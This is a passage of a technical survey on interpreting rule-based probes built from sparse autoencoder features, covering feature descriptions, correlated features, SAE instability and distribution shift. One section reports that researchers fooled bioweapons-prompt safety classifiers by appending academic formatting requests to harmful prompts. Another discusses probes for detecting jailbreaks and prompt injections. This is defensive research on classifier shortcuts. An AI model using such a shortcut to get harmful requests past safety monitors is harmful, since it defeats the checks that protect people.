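The descriptions in the CoLA and QNLI rules have almost no connection to the tasks. Legal terms have no obvious connection to grammar, and a feature for activism doesn't show whether a sentence answers a question. There are at least three possible explanations, and reading the rule doesn't show which is right. The descriptions may be wrong, and the "legal terms" feature may respond to something about sentence structure. The descriptions may also be accurate, if legal topics happen to appear more often with one label in this dataset. Finally, chance could have put a useless feature into a rule, although a rule made up entirely of such features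 would be unlikely to score 80% on 3,975 new sentences.

### How language models describe features

Language models write the descriptions, because an SAE has too many features for people to describe. The research group EleutherAI described a typical procedure in July 2024. An explainer model is given texts in which a feature fired, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a phrase that covers them. A scoring model then uses only that phrase to predict where the feature fires in other texts.

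A description can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would cover many texts where the feature is silent, while "stop after don't" would miss half of its uses. EleutherAI discusses four ways to score descriptions:

| Test | What the scoring model does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token; the score is the correlation with the real values | Tolerates descriptions that are too broad |
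| Detection | Picks out the texts in which the feature fires | Randomly chosen texts without the feature are too easy to reject |
| Fuzzing | Tells correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones | In EleutherAI's experiments, the model failed to spot the wrong marks |
| Generation | Writes new texts that should make the feature fire | Can miss some of the feature's uses |

Simulation scores are often low. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe safety-related features of a small Qwen model. The correlation between simulated and real activations averaged 0.33 for descriptions by DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. A correlation of 0.33 means the prediction accounts for about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations. Correlation also depends on how strongly a feature fires, so it is a strict test for a rule that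 uses only whether the feature fired. All three models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The scoring model can be fairly reliable. In *C²R* (2026), a paper about training SAEs, GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would fire on new samples and matched human annotators 97.3% of the time. But the test used only 15 new samples per feature. If a description is right 85% of the time, its score on 15 samples could be anything from 73% to 100%. Averaging such scores over the 128 features in the test makes them good enough to compare SAEs, but they are weak evidence about the four features in a particular rule.

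*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even a high-scoring description may fit many other features equally well. The paper also cites research in which SAEs fitted to randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing, scored about as well as SAEs fitted to trained models. A good score therefore doesn't show that the feature represents a concept the model has learned.

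Scoring features one at a time can also miss gaps in what a feature detects. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but don't fire on arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature fires instead. If the "personal name" feature doesn't fire on some names, the spam rule will flag offers that end with those names, even though the description looks correct.

Threshold features also make a rule harder to interpret, because they treat weak and strong firings the same. EleutherAI found that weak firings tend to fit a feature's description less well. Explainers given only the strongest examples also wrote descriptions too narrow for the rest. Such a description can be accurate for strong firings but wrong for many of the firings a rule counts.

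Some descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as names of researchers and scientific authors. Another feature separated clickbait from factual headlines with an AUROC of 0.967, but neither of its two descriptions would lead a reader to expect it in a clickbait rule. GPT-4o described it as mentions of events or items in particular settings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a separate experiment, connected it with travel and tourism.

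Published descriptions are therefore best treated as first guesses. They are also produced in bulk. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about a third of a cent per feature. A rule has only about four features, so its builder can check each one much more carefully.

### Checking a rule

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls a description a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour. The easiest way to start testing it is to read texts from the probe's own data, some where the threshold feature is 1 and some where it is 0. The first group should include weak firings, and the second should include near misses, such as messages that mention prices but don't offer anything. If the offer feature fires on messages like these, it may really be a price feature.

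Reading whole texts rather than snippets is important. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) had five PhD students try SAEfarer, a tool for examining SAE features in text classifiers. The tool showed the few words around each firing, and the students often asked for the full text. Pasting a snippet into the tool's test box could also fail to reproduce the original activation, because words outside the snippet had affected it.

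The next step is to write new texts that should and shouldn't make the feature fire. Weng and colleagues used pairs for this. They had a language model rewrite each text to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. If the feature fires on *C* of the *n* original texts and on *D* of the rewritten ones, then

precision = *C* / (*C* + *D*) and recall = *C* / *n*

For example, if the offer feature fires on 40 of 50 messages with offers and still fires on 10 after the offers are removed, its precision and recall are both 80%. The next step is to read those 10 messages to find out what else triggers it.

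New texts can also help to choose between descriptions. Neuronpedia describes one feature both as "threats or situations that pose a potential danger or risk" and as "terms related to threats or dangers, particularly in a political or social context". A sentence about a storm threatening the harvest fits the first, broader description better than the second. For the name feature, a list of a few hundred first names would reveal gaps of the kind that *DECODE* describes.

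Once the inputs are clear, the reader can check the logic by sorting labelled examples according to which features fired. A rule with four features has only 16 possible combinations, which are the rows of its truth table. Here are invented results for the two-feature spam rule on 200 spam messages and 200 others:

| Offer anywhere | Name at the end | Decision | Spam | Not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
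| no | no | pass | 28 | 130 |
| no | yes | pass | 2 | 46 |
| yes | no | flag | 152 | 18 |
| yes | yes | pass | 18 | 6 |

The rule classifies 334 of the 400 messages correctly, or 83.5%. Its errors have different causes:

- It misses 28 spam messages that contain neither an offer nor a name. To catch them, it would need another feature, because flagging that row would also flag 130 legitimate messages.
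- It wrongly flags 18 messages, which the reader should check for ordinary shopping talk or other false firings of the offer feature.
- It passes 24 messages that contain an offer and end with a name, although 18 of them are spam. Here the logic itself is at fault.

The reader can also switch a feature off by setting it to 0 for every message. Without the offer feature, the rule flags no messages and its accuracy falls to 50%. Without the name feature, it flags those 24 messages and its accuracy rises to 86.5%. "Offer anywhere" is therefore a better rule than the one with the name condition, at least on these messages. Because the reader used these messages to choose the change, only new ones can confirm it.

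SAEfarer offers a similar check for one feature at a time. It takes the texts on which a feature fires, counts them by true and predicted label, and can rank features by the share of those texts that the classifier gets wrong. For a short rule, the truth table is more informative because it shows the features in combination.

Switching off an input to the rule shows whether the probe depends on it, but not whether the language model does. To find features that drive a model's behaviour, researchers can compare two closely related models, only one of which shows that behaviour. OpenAI notes that the features whose activations differ most between the two need not cause the behaviour, so its researchers look for features with a large "attribution", an estimate of how much a feature's activation affects the output.

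### The shortcut in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Reading a probe can also reveal faults in its training data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found one while training classifiers at Anthropic to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). They describe the work as preliminary. They trained one logistic regression on raw activations from a middle layer and another, with an L1 penalty, on SAE features from the same layer. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included several synthetic datasets and one they call "human".

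One of the most heavily weighted features counted towards "harmless" and fired on formatting instructions for academic papers, such as a word limit or a request for italic headings. In three of the synthetic datasets, it fired on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had learned this correlation from its training data, although formatting instructions have no bearing on whether a prompt is dangerous.

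Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but not on the human one. Removing a feature shows how much a score depends on it, but not whether that dependence is legitimate. If the synthetic test sets share the training data's fault, a shortcut will raise the scores on them too, so the fall alone doesn't justify keeping the feature.

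They then used the shortcut to attack the classifiers. They made 900 new prompts by adding each of three academic requests, such as one for an abstract and keywords, to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as probably harmful, and both rated almost all the new ones as harmless. The probe on raw activations therefore had the same weakness, although its weights did not reveal it. When the researchers used its largest weights to look for a shortcut, they found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which changed few decisions.

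The study also includes a decision tree with two levels and three features, which is close to a rule-based probe. It checks for dangerous pathogens, how to make something airborne, and how to keep a pathogen alive. The thresholds are all near zero, so each split essentially tests whether a feature fired. The formatting feature isn't among the three, though a larger tree could still use it. Decision trees scored lower than logistic regression, and Bricken and colleagues recommend them only where ease of understanding matters more than performance.

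SAE features had mixed results on accuracy. On synthetic data, the classifier given each feature's largest value across the prompt matched or slightly beat the one given raw activations. On human data, classifiers that used only the last token did better. The feature classifier had a clearer lead on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier.

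The features used by the classifier were interpretable only if the prompts marked the human's and assistant's turns in the same way as the text used to train the language model and the SAE. A reader who tests a feature on new texts should therefore keep the same format. A classifier built on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct did about as well as one built on the features. A list of features can therefore leave out information about the label, even when a classifier built on it works well.

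### Faults in benchmark datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for faults in their benchmark datasets. For each dataset, they found the single feature that best predicted the label, then compared that feature's description with the task.

In one dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the best feature for telling them apart reached an AUROC of 0.82. The feature's description mentions statistical data, but the feature fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space. Any probe that reads the last token can exploit this difference. Rules with LAST features are especially vulnerable, because one punctuation feature could make up most of the rule.

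Text length caused a similar problem. In three tasks about news topics, a single feature reached an AUROC of about 0.99. Its description refers to mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was detecting the length of the text.

In CoLA, one feature fired on ungrammatical text but disagreed with some of the labels, and many of those labels were wrong. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as correct. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the models' majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers who had earlier judged sentences for CoLA's creators disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% are probably mistakes by the models. The feature also makes mistakes, such as firing on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which has an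 unusual word order but is correct English.

On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, this single feature matched the vote more often than a 128-feature SAE probe, which in turn did much better than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because the larger probes had learned some of the wrong labels, which a single feature has little capacity to do. The result favours very small probes, although SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in the benchmark's broader test with deliberately wrong labels.

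The doubtful labels also make the CoLA rule in *GateWatch* harder to evaluate. If 13–25% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge of grammar would score 75–87%. A rule that scores 80% could be nearly as good as a perfect judge, or it could partly be reproducing the labelling errors.

Kantamneni and colleagues then examined two of these faults closely and found that they could have detected both without SAE features. Logistic regression on raw activations also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences, including the one about tobacco. For the AI-text dataset, they ran the logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

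This seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' result, in which the raw probe led only to harmless thank-you phrases, probably because the two groups used different methods. Bricken and colleagues looked at individual coordinates with large weights, and single coordinates rarely mean much. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the output of the whole probe, which is meaningful because it is the probe's prediction.

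SAE features still have some advantages. Neuronpedia already has descriptions and examples for many of them, so a first look takes minutes. They can also show separately several influences that a dense probe combines in its output. If a probe relies partly on real signs of spam and partly on text length, a rule may list both, but the dense probe's strongest examples may show only whichever matters more.

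### A perfect score on fake news

In *GateWatch*, a Compile rule with at most five gates correctly classified all 2,095 articles in the fake-news test set. This result is worth checking for a shortcut, but *GateWatch* doesn't print the rule, so readers can't see which features it uses.

The result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rule made no errors on 2,095 articles, so its true error rate on articles from the same sources is very likely below 0.15%. But whether a story is true depends on events outside the text, and can't be determined from a handful of yes/no features. The rule must be using another difference between the two groups, such as topic, style or source.

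The difference is easy to detect, as the SAE probe scores 99.00% on this task and the best activation probe 99.86%. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature with an AUROC of 0.968 on its own, whose description mentions conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. They consider it a clever match for the task, and conspiracy theories are a plausible sign of fake news. But it might also fire on an accurate report about a conspiracy theory, so the perfect rule probably uses a cleaner signal.

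Compile also reached 100% when it could use activations from any layer but only at the last token. So the signal must be in how the articles end or in what the model carries forward to that token.

An obvious possibility is that the rule detects the publisher. If most of the real articles came from one news agency, its name or house style could separate them from the fake ones even if the rule picked up nothing about truth. To test this, one could remove agency names, datelines and closing lines from the articles and run the rule again. A stronger test would use real and fake articles from publishers that don't appear in the training data, where a collapse in accuracy would mean that the rule had been detecting publishers.

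### Whether people use rules better than weights

Spanioli and David didn't test whether people use their rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. Kerrigan and colleagues' pilot doesn't settle the question either, because all five participants used the same tool and none compared rules with weights. The participants wanted to see how features fired together, which a rule makes easier. But they also came across features that they couldn't interpret, or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own texts, and a rule made of such features would be just as puzzling.

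A fair experiment would give two groups the same four features, one group as a rule and the other as a list of weights. Comparing a four-feature rule with a probe that has thousands of weights would mostly test the effect of having fewer features, since four weights are also easy to read. Participants should predict the probe's decisions on new messages, to test whether they can follow the computation. They should also look for a shortcut that the researchers planted in the training data, because someone can predict every decision correctly without noticing that the probe is detecting the wrong thing.

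## Correlated features and unstable choices of feature

A probe can detect the wrong thing when two features predict the label about equally well in the training data and a short rule has room for only one. If the "promotional offer" feature and a feature for exclamation marks fire on nearly the same messages, a rule built on either has nearly the same accuracy. Chance differences in the training sample then determine which feature goes into the rule, and the one left out may be the concept the builder wanted to detect.

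### How a sparse learner picks one of several near-copies

The L1 penalty makes the choice between correlated features close to arbitrary. Suppose two features fire on exactly the same texts, and the best fit gives them a total weight of 2. The prediction error depends only on the total, and the penalty λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|) is 2λ whether the weights are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The objective is the same for all three solutions, so the result depends on details of the software, such as which weight it updates first. If the features differ on a few texts, the one that happens to fit those texts better usually gets most of the weight. A penalty on squared weights would be 4λ, 2λ and 4λ for the same three solutions, so it favors equal weights and keeps both features.

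Trees and formula searches also drop copies, because a second copy uses up a leaf or a gate without raising accuracy.

Statisticians have worked out when L1 selection finds the right features, at least for linear regression. They call the requirement the irrepresentable condition. It assumes that the label is a weighted sum of a small set *S* of features, plus noise. Take any feature *j* outside *S* and use linear regression to predict its values from the features in *S*. If *a*ⱼᵢ is the coefficient of feature *i* in that regression, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* in the true sum, the condition is

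| Σ *a*ⱼᵢ sign(*w*ᵢ) | < 1 for every *j* outside *S*

where the sum runs over the features in *S*. In words, no irrelevant feature may be too easy to reconstruct from the relevant ones. If the condition holds and λ is well chosen, L1 selection finds exactly the right features once there is enough data. If any total exceeds 1, even unlimited data doesn't make the selection reliable. Logistic regression has a similar condition, in which examples near the cut-off count for more.

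Overlapping features can easily break this condition. Suppose the label depends equally on a "loan offer" feature and an "insurance offer" feature, which never fire together, and a general "offer" feature fires whenever either of them does. The general feature is then the sum of the other two, so both coefficients are 1 and their total is 2. L1 selection will favour the general feature because using one weight instead of two halves the penalty. If the general feature also fires on charity appeals, and the training data contain none, the probe will wrongly flag them once deployed.

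A builder can't check the condition in advance, because that requires knowing *S*. The condition also doesn't separate a concept from a habit that accompanies it, because *S* contains every feature that helps predict the label in the training population. If a formatting habit helps predict the label there, the formatting feature belongs in *S*, and even a perfect selection method would select it.

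### An example with two features

This invented case has 462 training examples per class, as in most of Spanioli and David's tasks. Feature A represents the concept, and feature B represents a formatting habit.

| Feature | Fires on positives | Fires on negatives | Firing asymmetry | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| B | 92% | 5% | 0.87 | 93.5% |

These are the true rates, but a builder ranks the features by their rates in the sample. If A and B fire independently within each class, the gap between their sample asymmetries has a standard deviation of

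√[ (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) / 462 ] ≈ 0.024

The true gap is 0.02, so B ranks first in about four samples out of five. Two teams that collect separate samples from the same source would disagree about the best feature roughly a third of the time.

More data of the same kind stabilizes the choice but doesn't correct it. With ten times as many examples, B ranks first in more than 99% of samples. Closer overlap between the features has the same effect. If B fires on every text where A fires, plus another 2% of the positives, only about nine of the 924 texts distinguish the two features. B fits all nine, so it ranks first in nearly every sample. A also adds nothing to a rule that already contains B, so even a large gate budget won't get A included.

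Now suppose that the formatting habit stops going with the label, and B fires at random on half of all texts. The table returns to the version where A and B fire independently within each class:

| Rule | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy once B fires at random |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| B | 93.5% | 50.0% |
| A OR B | 94.7% | 71.3% |
| A AND B | 91.3% | 71.3% |

Validation data from the same source resemble the first column, so "A OR B" scores highest on them, followed by B. Choosing A alone lowers the score by about two points, for a benefit that cannot be measured on this data.

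Real probes also have near-equal alternatives. Spanioli and David give a spam rule with 96.80% test accuracy, whose five features come from layers 1, 28, 39 and 40. Their Search rule restricted to layer 20 scores 95.52% on the same task. The two rules share no features, yet the first classifies only six more of the 469 test messages correctly. A reader who sees only one rule could easily mistake its features for the only signs of spam. Spanioli and David build their rules from one fixed split of each task's training data, so nobody knows how many of the 527 features in their main set of probes would be selected again with a new sample.

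### Why SAE features overlap

Some of the overlap in *GateWatch* comes from using three token rules and 42 layers. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a concept with a feature at layer 26 is likely to have a similar one at layer 27.

An SAE can also split one concept across several features. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same process for neurons. They suggest that a small language model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text.

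Splitting a concept across several features lowers its rank in any ranking that scores features one at a time. Suppose feature A from the example splits into nine features that never fire together, so that each fires on 10% of positives and about 0.6% of negatives. Each has a firing asymmetry of about 0.09, far below B's 0.87. A five-gate rule could join six of the nine with OR. It would fire on 60% of positives and about 3% of negatives, for an accuracy of about 78%. B alone scores 93.5%, so the habit now scores much higher than the concept, although the nine features together contain the same information as A.

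The pieces may not match the concept either. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to the names of one type of athlete, and an "athlete" probe could combine them. But when they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about a particular sport, and that the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

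Feature absorption causes a different kind of overlap. A general feature doesn't activate where a more specific one does, even though the general concept is present. The SAE's training objective encourages this. For example, every discount is an offer, so an SAE could represent the word "discount" with two active features, one for offers and one for discounts. It could also add the offer direction to the discount feature's decoder vector and leave the offer feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty applies to one active feature instead of two.

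A rule that checks only the offer feature will then miss discounts. If discounts make up 2% of the training spam, adding "OR discount" raises accuracy by at most one percentage point on balanced data. That is one example in a validation set of 100, so the builder has little reason to add a gate for it.

Training the SAE on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens.

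### Features that disappear when the SAE is retrained

The features themselves also depend on chance, because SAE training starts from random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They compared features by their decoder vectors, the directions that the features add to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. This standard is loose because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and features that far apart can fire on different texts.

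On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. If each feature in a four-feature rule had that chance of reappearing, independently of the others, all four would reappear in a given run only about a third of the time. But many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable features fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable features' descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. This gives some reason to be suspicious of the punctuation features in the spam, clickbait and question-answering rules that Spanioli and David print, but the evidence is weak because those features come from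 a different model and a different type of SAE, and some stable features respond to single words too.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in each run but divided it up differently, so they aren't just noise. A weighted sum of the features from a new run could in principle recover a direction from an earlier one, but a rule that puts a threshold on a single feature can't combine them this way.

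Ghosh and colleagues measured how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data. They matched each feature to one in an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million tokens, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The third column of the table shows how often both methods gave the same match. The last column shows how often the matched features also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

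| Type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Matched features can detect different things. In one pair with medium similarity, one feature's description mentions cancer and medical research, and the other's mentions mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both lists. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree even less.

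Probe accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the choice of feature is stable. Probes that used a single SAE feature were about equally accurate at all data sizes, even where few features had a strict match.

In some models, the features that look most important are the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They cause a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one.

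Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions got worse when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They tried two main fixes:

- Remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but it requires a new SAE.
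- Keep the existing SAE and leave features that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of the features and raised the share to 77.5–96%. It does nothing to improve the SAE's reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan fitted logistic probes to the 20 SAE features with the highest mutual information on each of four text-classification tasks. Removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model. Gemma-2-9B, the model in *GateWatch*, doesn't have the problem, and 92% of its top 50 features had a match. That figure comes from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves at one layer, so it doesn't directly apply to the Google SAEs that Spanioli and David use. Even with the first fix, only 44% to 68% of all features had a match in another run.

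The instability doesn't change the decisions of a finished rule, which keeps using the encoder rows its builder chose. It matters when a new version of the model or the SAE requires rebuilding the probe, because the old features may no longer exist. It also matters when people treat a rule as evidence of which concepts the model represents.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer one way to reduce this instability. They pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable. The method requires training several SAEs where one would otherwise do, which is a lot of extra training for a probe that can read 42 layers.

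### Remedies for the rule itself

With the SAE fixed, a builder can still do several things about correlated features.

| Remedy | Main cost | Use on activation probes |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on resampled data and count how often each feature returns | Repeats the whole search, perhaps 100 times | Not part of *GateWatch* |
| Group features that fire on nearly the same texts | Needs a cut-off for "nearly the same" | Not part of *GateWatch* |
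| List the rules that are almost as accurate as the best one | The list can run to thousands | Goodfire scored every tree of up to three features from its shortlist |
| Select features jointly | Heavy computation, even for small sets | Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons |
| Remove a feature from the model and observe the effect | Extra runs of the model, and results that are hard to interpret | Gurnee and colleagues did this with single neurons |

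To resample the data in the A/B example, the builder draws 462 texts from each class with replacement, refits the rule and repeats. If the original sample has the expected gap of 0.02, B ranks first in about 80% of the refits and A in about 20%. A single rule would usually contain no sign that the choice between A and B is this unstable. The language model has to process the training texts only once, because every refit can reuse the same yes/no values.

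Selection counts can mislead when many features are interchangeable. If ten interchangeable features represent the same concept, each may be selected in only 10% of the refits. Someone who keeps only the features selected in at least half of the refits would discard all ten, even though every refit included a feature for that concept.

Grouping the copies first and counting groups solves that problem. One way is to group two features if the correlation between their yes/no values is above 0.9. In the version of the example where B fires wherever A does, the correlation is 0.98, so A and B are grouped. A reader who sees both descriptions side by side can then look at the nine texts that distinguish them. In the version where the two fire independently within each class, the correlation is 0.74, so they stay in separate groups. A lower cut-off would group this pair, but it would also group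 features that are less closely related.

A list of near-equal rules, which statisticians call a Rashomon set, lets a person choose on grounds other than accuracy. In the example, the list would include both A at 92.5% and B at 93.5%, and someone who knows the task could decide to give up one point of accuracy for a rule about the concept. Short rules suit this approach because people can read several of them. But if each feature in a four-feature rule has ten near-copies, there are 10,000 versions of the same rule, so correlated features have to be grouped first here too. Goodfire's brute-force search had already scored every candidate tree, so picking out those close to the best would have required no further fitting.

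Joint selection looks for the best set of features instead of the best individual ones. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlisted neurons by their difference in means, then used an algorithm that finds the best set of *k* shortlisted neurons for a linear probe and proves that the set is optimal. This is feasible only for small *k*. For larger sets, they fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and refitted with fewer and fewer neurons.

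Joint selection avoids choosing redundant features, but it can't recover the concept in the A/B example. B is the best single feature on the training distribution, so with enough data a provably optimal search for one feature will return B. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, and they recommend removing the neurons already found and fitting again. Removing B and refitting once finds A, and the small drop in accuracy shows that B wasn't essential. The builder still has to decide which of the two is the concept.

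### What ablation can and can't settle

Ablating a feature, which means setting it to zero inside the language model, tests whether the model uses it. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to French text in their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8%, and other languages were nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Ablating neurons that predict facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's ability to classify those people. The researchers suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier or may store it in more than one place.

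Redundancy can also hide features from someone building a probe. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some features involved in chat models' refusals of harmful requests become active only after others are removed. A feature that never fires on the training texts has a firing asymmetry of zero, so it can't be found by ranking features by their firing rates.

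A large effect can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan found that when several features jointly rebuild the dominant direction, removing one can do damage because the others no longer cancel out. The result also depends on what replaces the feature. When they replaced its value at every token with random values from its usual range, 4% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 83% when they replaced the value only where the feature had fired.

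For a spam probe, ablation can show that the model uses B but not that B means spam. A language model probably uses formatting features to predict the next token, so B could easily pass the test without meaning spam.

### Collecting texts that separate the features

The most direct way to choose between A and B is to collect texts in which one is active and the other is not. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the dataset contains only the names of people, a feature for anything political will predict the label as well as a feature for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a feature for any person's name will predict it almost as well. The choice of negative examples therefore determines which wrong features we can rule out.

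They ran into this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95 on their dataset, in which the negatives were random words from elsewhere in the text. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negatives to affect the score.

For the A/B example, it would be enough to write ten new positives without the formatting habit and ten new negatives with it. If B tracks the habit exactly, a rule based on B gets all 20 wrong, while a rule based on A should get 18 or 19 right. This test works only if someone has already thought of the habit, so it helps to list the features the rule left out.

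## Testing the probe on data unlike its training data

Twenty hand-written texts can expose a formatting habit that someone has already thought of. A probe in use also receives data that differ from its training data in ways nobody foresaw (distribution shift). Spanioli and David report accuracy on static benchmarks but no test on shifted data, and they leave real monitoring traffic to future work. The available evidence comes mostly from dense probes and from SAE probes that add up weighted features, so it applies only indirectly to short rules.

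### Three ways a threshold feature can fail

Take a spam rule with one condition: flag the message if the "promotional offer" feature fires anywhere. On balanced data, its accuracy depends on how much more often the feature fires on spam than on other messages. Shifted data can lower it in three ways, shown here with invented figures:

| Test data | Fires on spam | Fires on other messages | Fires overall | Accuracy |
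|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 85% | 12% | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| Spanish emails | 30% | 4% | 17% | 63% |
| Long email threads | 92% | 61% | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Mail to a shop | 49% | 48% | 48.5% | 50.5% |

The feature mostly stops firing on Spanish emails, so the rule misses spam. It fires too often in long threads, which causes false alarms. In mail to a shop, it fires exactly as often as in training, but it no longer predicts whether an email is spam, because genuine customers also write about offers.

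A NOT in a rule reverses the first two effects. For example, if the "personal name" feature doesn't fire on names in another script, a rule that requires "no name at the end" will flag more messages.

### New topics, formats and languages

A new topic often stops a feature from firing, because many SAE features are narrow. Spanioli and David's spam rule includes features for insurance offers and online lending, and a fake parcel notice would probably trigger neither. A new format mainly affects LAST features. If a mail program adds "Sent from my phone" to every message, the last token is never a name, so the condition "no name at the end" is always true.

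A feature can also fail to fire on text in a new language, especially if the SAE's training data contained little text in that language. The evidence on translated text is mixed. Logistic regression on raw activations beat an SAE probe on Kantamneni and colleagues' altered test texts, but Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifier beat their raw-activation classifier on translated prompts.

Dense probes also do worse on new sources of data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained dense probes to detect malicious inputs to language models, using 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat. They tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training data. They cite an earlier study by Fomin in which malicious-input classifiers scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower when tested this way than under ordinary cross-validation. They also cite Wang and colleagues,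 whose probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical instruction patterns.

David and Fomin added a short instruction after each input, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points. They did not test rules, but the method might also help a rule with LAST features, because every input would then end with the same words.

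Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how performance changes as the training data become less like the test data. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's own answer is reliable. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers and 0 for chance. The table gives average scores for one type of probe, a small neural network, on short answers by Llama-3.1-8B:

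| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets for different tasks | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability that the model assigns to its own answer, a score that needs no training, reached 0.57 on the same tests and beat nearly every probe on shifted data. On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on shifted data.

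The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data but a large one on shifted data, where early and final layers did much worse than middle ones. The choice of tokens also mattered more on shifted data. Averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data and reading only the last token scored 0.57, but after training on different tasks the scores were 0.25 and 0.09.

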